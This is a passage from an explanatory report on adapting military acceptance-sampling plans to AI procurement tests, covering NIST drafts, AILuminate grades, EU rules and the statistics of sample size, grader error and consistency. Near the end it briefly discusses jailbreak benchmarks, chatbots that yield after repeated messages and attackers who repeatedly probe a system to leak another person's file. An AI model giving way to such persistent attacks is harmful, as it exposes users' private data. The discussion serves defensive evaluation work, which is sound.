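Naming a particular benchmark would solve that problem, but some of the state contracts run for ten years or more, and the benchmark could be out of date long before they end. To be worth copying, the clause would have to refer to a plan that somebody keeps up to date and state which edition applies when a new model arrives.

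## Which existing documents come closest to a standard AI test plan?

AILuminate, a graded safety test for chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closest to a standard AI test plan. It has a fixed set of test prompts and a published scale of grades, so a buyer could name a minimum grade in a contract. The US government and its partners abroad have written guidance on how to test a model, but they leave the size of the test and the pass mark to whoever runs it. Neither they nor MLCommons has published rules for what a buyer should do when a model fails.

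MIL-STD-105 provided all of these in a form that an inspector could use without knowing statistics, but it left the definition of a defect to the product specification. A chatbot rarely has a specification as exact as a lamp's, so an AI test plan would also have to define what to test.

### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

NIST's centre for AI testing, now called CAISSI, has a mandate that includes developing guidelines and helping industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. On 30 January 2026, under its earlier name CAISI, the centre published a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Guidance that an international group of governments completed in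 July still refers readers to the January draft.

In the first of the draft's three stages, the tester writes down what the test should measure and how someone will use the result, then chooses benchmarks. For each benchmark, the tester records whether it measures the ability directly or only something related to it. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks that stay the same over time and have answers a tester can check, and less suitable for subjective tasks or those where a person works alongside the AI. By that standard, a benchmark would suit a tool that copies dates from application forms better than one that advises applicants on what to do next.

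In the second stage, the tester designs the procedure and runs the test. This includes deciding how to word the items, how many times to give the model each one and whether the model may use the internet. Smith notes that NIST treats internet access as an especially important choice, because a model could look up the answers.

The third stage covers analysis and reporting. NIST wants testers to give a confidence interval or standard error with each score and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured. A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, offers NIST's own statistical method for estimating the uncertainty in scores.

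Suppose a county follows all this advice and finds that a chatbot answers 320 of 400 questions about welfare benefits correctly. It reports a score of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 84%. Readers can see what the county did and how precise the result is. But the county had to choose the 400 questions itself, and it still has to decide whether 80% is good enough. A neighbouring county could follow the same advice but ask 50 different questions and set a pass mark of 95%.

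The draft would also be hard for a purchasing officer to use alone. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, although it expects purchasing staff to benefit from the reports.

### What commenters asked NIST to add

National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is a joint response from eighteen civil society organisations, led by the Alliance. Before writing it, the Alliance tried out the draft guidance on a real question, whether language models steer homebuyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. It concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when the tester decides what to measure, since a well-run test can miss discrimination if nobody planned to look for it.

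The groups therefore asked NIST to name two kinds of discrimination as things to test for in housing, lending, employment and similar fields. One is disparate treatment, where a model answers otherwise identical requests differently depending on the person's race or other protected group. The other is disparate impact, where the results are worse for one group even though the model treats all requests the same way.

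They also asked for "recommended courses of action" for cases where a test finds harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. MIL-STD-105 included such instructions in its switching and stopping rules. The draft has none, which is a serious gap for a buyer. An agency that discovers biased answers after signing a contract has to decide for itself whether to demand a correction, restrict the system's use or stop using it.

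The Alliance's trial also raised doubts about how far testers can rely on automated grading. People who read the raw answers found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The Alliance warned that a developer may withdraw the language model that grades the answers, which breaks the test even if the model being tested has not changed.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects to the draft's emphasis on accuracy. It draws on a study of 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. The models' reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while their accuracy rose steadily. The comment calls these findings preliminary because the study used few benchmarks.

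Two AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) can be equally accurate but differ in reliability. For example, both might score 70% on a test of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30, so a buyer can avoid using it for those 30. The second has a 70% chance of completing any task on any attempt. If each agent tries every task five times, the first completes 70 tasks on all five attempts and the second only about 17. The Princeton researchers therefore want running each task several times to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

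They also complain that an accuracy score counts every failure equally, whether an agent returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. MIL-STD-105 dealt with this problem by dividing defects into classes. The researchers point to aviation, where the reliability required of a system depends on the consequences of its failure, and suggest similar thresholds for AI.

Their letter also helps to explain why NIST might hesitate to set a general pass mark. They say that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person who checks its work but not to work alone. This is a good argument against one threshold for all uses, but a weaker one against a table of thresholds from which buyers choose, since MIL-STD-105 had 26 AQLs and no default.

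The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) adds that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results, and asks NIST to consider readers without technical training. NIST said in its call for comments that it did not plan to publish the responses, and it does not appear to have answered any of these objections publicly. A final version would show which objections it accepted.

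### Custom tests instead of a standard one

NIST's next draft on the subject, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), moved further from a ready-made plan. Published for comment in August, it describes a four-stage method that each organisation uses to design its own assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights concludes that a company should ask whether it learned what it needed to know from the test about the system in its intended use, rather than aim to show that the system has "passed TEVV".

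The military tables suited many products because they standardised only the sample sizes and acceptance numbers, although most American engineers in the 1930s had thought their own product was a special case. NIST could likewise publish a table of how many tasks to use and how many failures to allow, and leave the choice of tasks to each buyer. That would allow for the wide variety of AI products, which is the argument for custom tests. A test of medical note-writing would reveal little about a tool that screens job applications, and a good score on an irrelevant test could give a buyer false confidence.

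NIST is also extending its guidance to other kinds of test, and on 24 November 2026 it opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February. SI stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses in CAISSI's name, and uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system compared with, for example, an internet search. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI, which has a partnership with CAISSI, published DualChem, a benchmark of risks in chemistry, in October.

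### The International Network's guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance that refers to NIST's draft, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first best-practice document and links its completion to a meeting in Seoul. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, who are neither the developer nor the buyer, and assumes they will use existing benchmarks rather than write new ones.

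The Network's guidance is more specific than the accounts of NIST's draft about separating the items used for adjustments from those used for the final score. Testers often adjust the wording of a prompt or the model's settings to get a fair picture of what the model can do. If they do this on the same items they use for the final score, the score may be too high, because they have fitted the test to those items. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It advises testers to set aside two to five items for a first look, use 70–80% of the items for adjustments and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

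Following this advice widens the margin of error. If a tester with a 500-item benchmark keeps a quarter of the items for the final score, that score is based on only 125 items, and the margin of error for a model that scores 80% doubles from about 3.5 percentage points to 7. The Network accepts that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that a tester with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for adjustments.

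For the final test, the Network recommends a power analysis, a calculation of how many items a tester needs to detect a difference of a given size. It gives no minimum number of items. This approach is statistically sound, but the tester first has to decide what size of difference matters. A user of MIL-STD-105 needed only the lot size, the inspection level and the AQL.

One recommendation, preregistration, does resemble a sampling plan. Testers document their experiments and have them reviewed and approved before they begin work on the model, so they can't choose a more flattering method after seeing the results. A contract could require preregistration without naming a benchmark, though the buyer would still have to add a pass mark.

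The Network left much of what a public buyer needs out of its scope:

- how to build a new evaluation
- how to interpret the results
- tests of AI agents
- attempts to get round a model's safeguards
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- tests of professional skill that require an expert to judge the work
- uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, a newer field

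The guidance has no pass mark because interpreting results is outside its scope. GSA's AI clause covers agents and allows tests for bias, but the guidance doesn't advise on either, so an agency using the clause would have to look elsewhere. The Network also says it is an open question which steps a tester with little money should do first, which is probably the first thing a small county would ask.

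### How AILuminate works

MLCommons, by contrast, built an actual test, AILuminate. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) covered its launch in December 2024. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that version 1.1 added French in February 2025. In mid-2026 MLCommons was still describing the safety test as version 1.0, with results in English and French and more languages in development.

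The test measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a prompt designed to elicit one. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced the test, lists the 12 hazard categories that the prompts cover. Five concern crime or weapons: violent crime, nonviolent crime, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons. The other seven are hate, sexual content, self-harm and suicide, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

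Each language has more than 24,000 prompts. MLCommons publishes 12,000 for practice and keeps 12,000 private for the official test. A developer can therefore check its chatbot on similar prompts before applying for a grade, much as a lamp maker could inspect its own lamps before delivery. The chatbot receives one prompt at a time and answers each one once. MLCommons then uses a group of AI models it has tuned for the purpose to check whether each answer violates the test's written guidelines.

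MLCommons grades a system by comparing its share of violating answers with that of a reference system. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines the results of two open-weight models, which anyone can download. They are the two safest on the test among models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The table below shows what each grade would allow if the official test used 12,000 prompts and the reference system gave violating answers to an illustrative 2% of them.

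| Grade | Share of violating answers | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12–119 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 120–360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 361–720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 720 |

With so many prompts, the test can distinguish between low rates of violating answers. The formula for the operating characteristic curve applies if the prompts are a random sample of similar ones and the graders make no mistakes. A chatbot that gives violating answers to 0.05% of such prompts would then get an Excellent grade 98% of the time, while one at 0.2% would get it about once in 400 tests. The largest single sample for normal inspection in MIL-STD-105, 2,000 units, could not have distinguished these two chatbots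 nearly as well.

Grading errors could easily undermine this precision. If the AI graders wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, a perfectly safe chatbot would receive about 12 violations on average and miss the top grade slightly more than half the time. The graders could also miss violations and let unsafe answers through. A grade near the top of the scale may therefore depend as much on the quality of the graders as on the quality of the chatbot.

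### Could a contract use the grades?

A contract could name AILuminate almost as briefly as contracts once named MIL-STD-105D. When companies quote an official grade, MLCommons requires them to state the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested and the date they retrieved the result. A buyer could put most of these details in a contract and require, for example, a grade of at least Very Good. A purchasing officer could check the result without understanding how the graders work.

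The buyer would have to choose the minimum grade carefully, because most of the scale is relative. MLCommons describes Good as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art. In the example above, a chatbot with that grade could give violating answers to up to 3% of the prompts. That rate might be acceptable in a tool for a company's own programmers but not in one for teenagers seeking help with depression.

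A product's relative grade can also change when the product does not. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 1.2% of prompts. Against a reference rate of 2%, it gets a Good. If small open-weight models improve and a later edition uses a reference rate of 0.6%, the same chatbot gets a Fair. This keeps the test demanding as the technology improves, but a supplier could breach a long contract without having changed anything. Naming the version in the contract would avoid that, but would mean using an old standard. An AQL of 1.0% meant the same in 1963 and 1989, so it did not have this problem.

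The test also covers less than public buyers want to know. It uses only single exchanges, so a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request at first and gives in after ten more messages could still do well. MLCommons excluded bias from version 1.0 because detecting it requires longer or repeated conversations. AILuminate doesn't measure whether answers are useful either, so a chatbot that refused every request would presumably get the top grade. Of the qualities that GSA's clause names, AILuminate mainly covers safety, so an agency would need other tests for bias and truthfulness.

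MLCommons has begun to address one weakness with a separate jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much less safe a system becomes when someone uses prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. The benchmark was still a version 0.5 draft in mid-2026. MLCommons tested only open-weight models and did not name them in the results, so buyers could not use the results to choose between products.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) also announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It described the programme as a commitment to build a way of evaluating AI reliability that connects general standards to how actual systems perform. If the programme later specifies when a system must be retested and when it loses its grade, it would supply the rules about failure that AILuminate lacks.

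### International and European standards

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its work on AI. Like the NHS's clinical risk standard, it applies to the supplier's process, so a company can comply without any of its models reaching a particular score.

Another ISO/IEC series, 42119, covers AI testing. Part 2, published in 2025, applies general software testing methods to AI. MLCommons is helping to write Part 8, which will give guidance on building and using benchmarks and assessing the quality of generative AI. Based on that description, Part 8 should help a buyer judge whether a benchmark is good, but it would not give the buyer a specific test to run or a score to require.

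In 2025, NIST also published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, a preliminary text that standards bodies can develop into a standard. NIST described the proposed document as an overarching framework for designing suitable tests, to be used alongside the ISO/IEC standards. It would therefore also leave the content of the test to the user.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a pass mark. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A developer that finds its system on the market does not comply with the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. However, developers choose the metrics and thresholds themselves, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor NIST's risk management framework mandates a specific benchmark.

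European standards could fill in some of the detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act's requirements on high-risk systems, including accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission has formally recognised such a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Developers may use another method, but they must then show that it is sufficient, so they have a strong reason to choose the standard. This could make a test plan the default across Europe without making it compulsory. But the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft released for public comment, that October, covered quality management rather than product testing.

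For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on its voluntary code of practice. The International Network notes that the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds in real use) and reproducibility (the result is the same when somebody repeats the work). A developer could meet all three conditions even if its model failed the test badly.

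### The documents compared

A buyer could combine several of these documents into a rough test plan. The buyer could require a minimum AILuminate grade, ask an independent tester to check other qualities under the Network's guidance, and repeat both tests whenever the supplier replaces the model. The buyer would still have to write its own rules for failures, such as how long the supplier has to correct the problem and how many failed tests end the contract.

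| Document | What to test | How many items | What result passes | What follows a failure | Can a non-specialist apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-105D | Left to the product specification | Set by tables | Set by tables | Tightened inspection, then a stop | Yes |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Tester chooses | Tester chooses | Not set | Not set | No |
| International Network guidance | Tester chooses from existing benchmarks | Tester calculates | Out of scope | Not set | No |
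| AILuminate | 12 categories of hazard | 12,000 private prompts per language | Five grades, from which the buyer chooses a minimum | Not set | Yes, by reading the grade |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Accuracy, robustness and security, among others | Developer chooses | Developer sets a threshold in advance | Developer must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | No |

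## Does the mathematics of acceptance sampling carry over to AI tests?

The formula behind MIL-STD-105 applies to an AI test if the buyer draws the test tasks at random from the work the system will do and grades the answers correctly. A result on 80 such tasks is then as informative as a result on 80 lamps. These conditions are realistic for a system with one well-recorded job, but much less realistic for a general chatbot. Even when they hold, no sample of practical size can rule out a very rare failure, and the switching rules are too slow for a supplier that delivers only a few new versions a year.

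### Units, lots and defects

The lamps in a lot differ from one another, and a sampling plan deals with the chance that the inspector picks unusually good or bad ones. Copies of one model version are identical, so an inspector would learn no more from 80 copies than from one. Test results can still vary by chance, because some tasks are harder for the system than others and because the system may answer the same task differently on different attempts. The unit is therefore one attempt at one task. The 1989 text of MIL-STD-105 defines a unit broadly enough to include this, since it allows a unit to be "an operation" and lists services, data and records among the things a buyer could inspect.

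| Acceptance sampling | Lamps | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One lamp | One attempt at one task |
| Lot | 1,000 lamps delivered together | All the tasks the buyer will give one version |
| Defective | A lamp that fails the specification | An answer that breaks the buyer's written rules |
| Random draw | Picking lamps by random number | Picking tasks at random from records of real work |
| Series of lots | Successive deliveries | Successive versions |

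The lot is the hardest part to match, because most of the tasks a buyer cares about lie in the future. Sometimes, however, there is a real lot. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to copy dates from 50,000 old case files. The 50,000 finished records are a lot, and the military tables apply unchanged. At level II and an AQL of 1.0%, an inspector checks 500 records, and the agency accepts the lot if ten or fewer are wrong. It would accept about 99% of lots with a 1% error rate and about 12% of lots with a 3% error rate.

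AI developers face the same situation when they pay people to label training data. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies single, double and sequential sampling plans to labelled datasets and checks the operating characteristic curves by simulation. A developer can have people correct a rejected dataset, just as a supplier can repair a rejected lot.

A buyer can't sort a rejected model version into good and bad copies, but the buyer can sometimes sort the tasks, for example by letting the system answer questions about deadlines and sending questions about immigration status to staff. This works only if the failures fall into groups that someone can recognise in advance.

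The buyer also has to decide what to test. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks to see how well the rankings would hold up with new tasks or a different scaffold. On a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfectly reliable), rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. These results support the approach in GSA's clause, which lets agencies test the system as the contractor has configured it.

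### A plan for a document-answering system

Suppose a state benefits agency wants a system that answers caseworkers' questions from its policy manuals. Caseworkers already send such questions to a help desk, which has a log of 240,000 from the past year. The agency could write an evaluation plan as follows:

1. Fix the system under test, including the model version, the instructions, the manuals and the search tool.
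2. Define a failure. An answer fails if it states a rule that the manuals don't support or leaves out a condition that would change the decision.
3. Number the logged questions and draw 80 at random.
4. Run the system once on each question.
5. Have a policy specialist grade the answers, and accept the system if two or fewer fail.

This is the letter-J plan that the earlier sections applied to lamps. It has a 95% chance of accepting a system that fails on 1% of questions and a 23% chance of accepting one that fails on 5%.

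*Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019), which deals with European rules for measuring instruments, states that the formula assumes each item has the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. Drawing AI test questions at random meets the equal-probability assumption, even though a simple question might have a 0.1% chance of failure and a hard one 20%. Before the draw, each of the 80 places in the sample is equally likely to go to any question in the log, so each has the same chance of producing a failure, which is the average over the whole log. An agency that picked 80 questions by hand would lose this guarantee.

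The agency can't choose its sample size from the military tables in the usual way, because the tables start from the lot size and the system has no fixed number of future questions. A better method is to choose two points on the operating characteristic curve. *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2021) notes that two such points determine a plan. If the agency wants to accept a system with a 1% failure rate at least 95% of the time, and one with a 5% failure rate no more than 10% of the time, it can use 132 questions and allow up to three failures. MIL-STD-105 has no plan of that size, so a user of the tables would need 200 questions.

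A system can pass with two failures among the 80 answers. The observed failure rate is then 2.5%, but the agency can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 7.7%. Passing at an AQL of 1% therefore doesn't show that the system is wrong at most once in a hundred questions, though a caseworker might reasonably read it that way.

### What a stricter demand costs

Now suppose the agency wants to be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than 0.1% of questions. The cheapest test that can show this allows no failures at all. A system with a failure rate of $p$ gets through $n$ independent tasks without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The agency needs this probability to be no more than 5% when $p$ is 0.1%:

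$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 2{,}995$$

The table shows how the number grows. The grading time assumes that a specialist needs five minutes per answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed, with no failures | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

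Showing a failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many tasks. Allowing for an unlucky failure or two requires even more. To show a rate below 0.1%, the agency needs about 4,740 tasks if it tolerates one failure and about 6,290 if it tolerates two.

The test would also reject many good systems. A system that fails on 0.05% of questions has half the failure rate the agency allows, but only a 22% chance of answering 2,995 questions without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system could fail no more than about once in 58,000 questions. A supplier would therefore want either a much larger sample or a looser limit.

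Manufacturers avoided some of this cost by measuring the units they inspected instead of counting the defective ones, as with the capability index in the early draft of MIL-STD-1916. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) combines random sampling with capability analysis and applies the method to two AI products. The method may work well when the buyer's requirement concerns a measured quantity, such as the size of a forecasting error. It helps less when an AI product invents a rule in an answer about benefits, because there is usually no measurement that moves gradually towards a limit before the failure.

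### Why related questions count for less

The figure of 2,995 assumes independent tasks. Test writers often save effort by writing several questions about each document, and a system that misreads the document may get all of them wrong. Statisticians describe the overlap by a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For $n$ items in groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

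$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the agency writes ten questions about each of 100 documents and the correlation is 0.5, its 1,000 questions give the same precision as $1{,}000/5.5$, or about 182, independent questions, such as one about each of 182 different documents. At a score of 80%, the margin of error is then 5.8 percentage points instead of 2.5. Writing more questions about the same 100 documents hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would give only the precision of 200 independent ones.

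Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in agent benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine varied benchmarks raised the projected reliability of ranking models across many kinds of agent work from 0.44 to 0.75.

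*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups its 544 easy questions into 136 families of four, to test whether a model that answers one version also answers close variants. A margin of error calculated as though all 544 questions were independent would be too narrow. If the correlation within families were 0.5, the 544 questions would give about as much precision as 218 independent ones.

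### NIST's method for the uncertainty in a score

NIST's AI 800-3 addresses this kind of problem for benchmark scores. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the particular items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all similar items. Estimates of the two can be nearly the same but have very different margins of error.

The uncertainty has two sources. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between questions, which is large when the model nearly always gets some questions right and others wrong. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance within questions, which is large when the model wavers on the same question. If a tester runs $n$ independent questions $k$ times each, the variance of the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

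$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)$$

For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears, because the questions are fixed and only the model's wavering is left to chance. Suppose a model scores 80%, with a variance of 0.12 between questions and 0.04 within them. The margins of error, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Test | Total runs | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
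|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once each | 200 | ±2.8 | ±5.5 |
| 200 questions, five times each | 1,000 | ±1.2 | ±5.0 |
| 1,000 questions, once each | 1,000 | ±1.2 | ±2.5 |

The benefits agency cares about future questions, so it should spend most of its budget on new questions rather than repeats. It still needs some repeats, because a tester who runs every question only once can't separate the variance between questions from the variance between answers to the same question.

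NIST's *New Report*, the official summary of AI 800-3, describes what happens when testers don't distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer choosing between such a pair would have good evidence that one model did better on this test, but not that it would do better on another.

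NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a technique that other fields already use. A simple version for test questions is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that AI model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, $a_i$ is the model's ability and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty. The technique treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. For example, an AI model with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty (zero), a 97% chance on an easy question with a difficulty of −2, and a 35% chance on a hard one with a difficulty of 2. When many AI models answer the same questions, a tester can use all the results to estimate how hard each question is.

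NIST tried the technique on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simpler methods, and the margins of error were often smaller. The smaller margins depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which a tester can partly check against the data.

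NIST also used the results to examine the benchmarks themselves. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, results were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On the logic problems, results on individual questions were less consistent. A buyer could try to identify and avoid the kind of table that causes errors, but would find it harder to predict the failures in logic.

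None of these calculations corrects for a poor choice of questions. The margin of error for generalized accuracy applies to questions like those in the benchmark, and those questions may be quite unlike a benefits agency's work.

### Systems that give different answers to the same task

An AI system may answer the same question differently each time, whereas two measurements of a lamp's brightness should nearly agree. The 80-task plan is still valid if the agency draws fresh questions and runs each once, because the formula covers variation in both the questions drawn and the system's answers. The result estimates the average failure rate. But the agency can't learn from single runs whether two caseworkers who ask the same question will get the same answer.

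Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the study behind the Princeton letter to NIST. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Where they could, the researchers turned off the models' random choice of words, so that any remaining differences between attempts came from causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

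Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, including the newest, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Even with the newer models included, overall reliability lagged behind accuracy, as in the letter. Overall reliability also includes how well a model handles rephrased requests and predicts its own chances of success. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so results might differ with another scaffold.

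More recent evidence on much simpler tasks supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues reported that the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of their easy questions right on a single try. When the models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Part of the drop is to be expected, since a system with a 97% chance of success on each try gets four independent tries all right only 89% of the time. But it still matters to a caseworker who relies on the system all day, because the chance of at least one error grows with repeated use in the same way.

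The benefits agency could test for consistency by running each of the 80 questions five times and counting a question as failed if any of the five answers is wrong. Suppose two systems both give wrong answers 1% of the time. The first always fails on the same 1% of questions, so it passes the plan 95% of the time. The second has a 1% chance of failing each time it answers any question, so it gives at least one wrong answer on 4.9% of questions and passes only 24% of the time. The stricter rule therefore distinguishes between two systems that would pass a single-run test equally often, but it requires grading 400 answers instead of 80.

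A statistical model can reduce the number of repeated runs a test needs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a method that estimates reliability over repeated runs from five attempts per task and closely matches results based on 80. An agency would still have to collect enough different tasks, because extra attempts at the same tasks do little to show how the system handles tasks outside the sample.

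### When there is no agreed population of tasks

The benefits agency had a log to draw from, but a buyer of a general assistant may have nothing similar. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents. Calculating the probability requires a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system and fixed limits on how people will use it. An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and it may reach the right result by an unsafe route.

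This objection is strong against a single failure rate for a general chatbot but weaker for a narrow product, since an agency can define the job in its contract and sample from records of that job. Even then, the mix of tasks can change. Suppose 80% of the help desk's questions are routine, and the system fails on 0.5% of those and 5% of the complex ones. Its overall failure rate is 1.4%. If caseworkers learn to answer routine questions themselves and half of the remaining questions are complex, the rate rises to 2.75% without any change in the system.

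If the agency samples routine and complex questions separately, it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. The military standard allowed a buyer to divide a lot into parts and draw from each in proportion to its size. But the agency can't recalculate for a kind of question that did not exist when it took the sample, such as one about a new benefit. A March 2026 NIST report describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in use, in addition to testing them before deployment.

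### How grading errors change the result

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every defective. If $p$ is the true failure rate, $f$ the share of good answers that the grader wrongly fails, and $m$ the share of bad answers that it misses, then the failure rate that the test measures is

$$p(1-m)+(1-p)f$$

Suppose a system fails 1% of tasks, and an automated grader misses 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. The measured failure rate is then 2.9%, and the system's chance of passing the 80-task plan falls from 95% with perfect grading to 59%. If the grader instead misses half of the bad answers but never fails a good one, the chance of accepting a system with a 5% failure rate rises from 23% to 68%.

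Strict tests are much more sensitive to such errors. If the grader wrongly fails one good answer in 1,000, a flawless system has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 tasks without a recorded failure. The agency can fix this by having a specialist review every answer the grader fails, since a good system would have only a few. Finding the bad answers the grader missed takes more work, because someone has to check a sample of those it passed.

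Published benchmarks contain errors on this scale and larger. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A wrong answer key makes a confident, correct model look overconfident. When the faulty tasks were removed, measured accuracy rose substantially and models appeared better at judging when they were right.

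### Users who look for failures

A random sample estimates how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their study for a similar reason, since they measure reliability under natural variation and accidental faults. A hostile user chooses the tasks, so the average failure rate on ordinary tasks is a poor predictor of that user's chance of making the system fail.

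Suppose one in 10,000 possible requests would make the benefits system reveal another person's file. A sample of 2,995 random requests has a 74% chance of missing all of them. An attacker who finds one can reuse and share it, and it will probably work on every copy of that version. A fault in one lamp, by contrast, does not affect the others in its lot.

Persistence also helps the attacker. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 300 give 95%. A security test should therefore measure how much effort a skilled attacker needs to cause a failure, and what the attacker gains, instead of reporting a defect rate. A contract can specify the number of testers, their time and their access, but no table of sample sizes can convert the result into a probability that the system is safe.

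### Rare catastrophic failures

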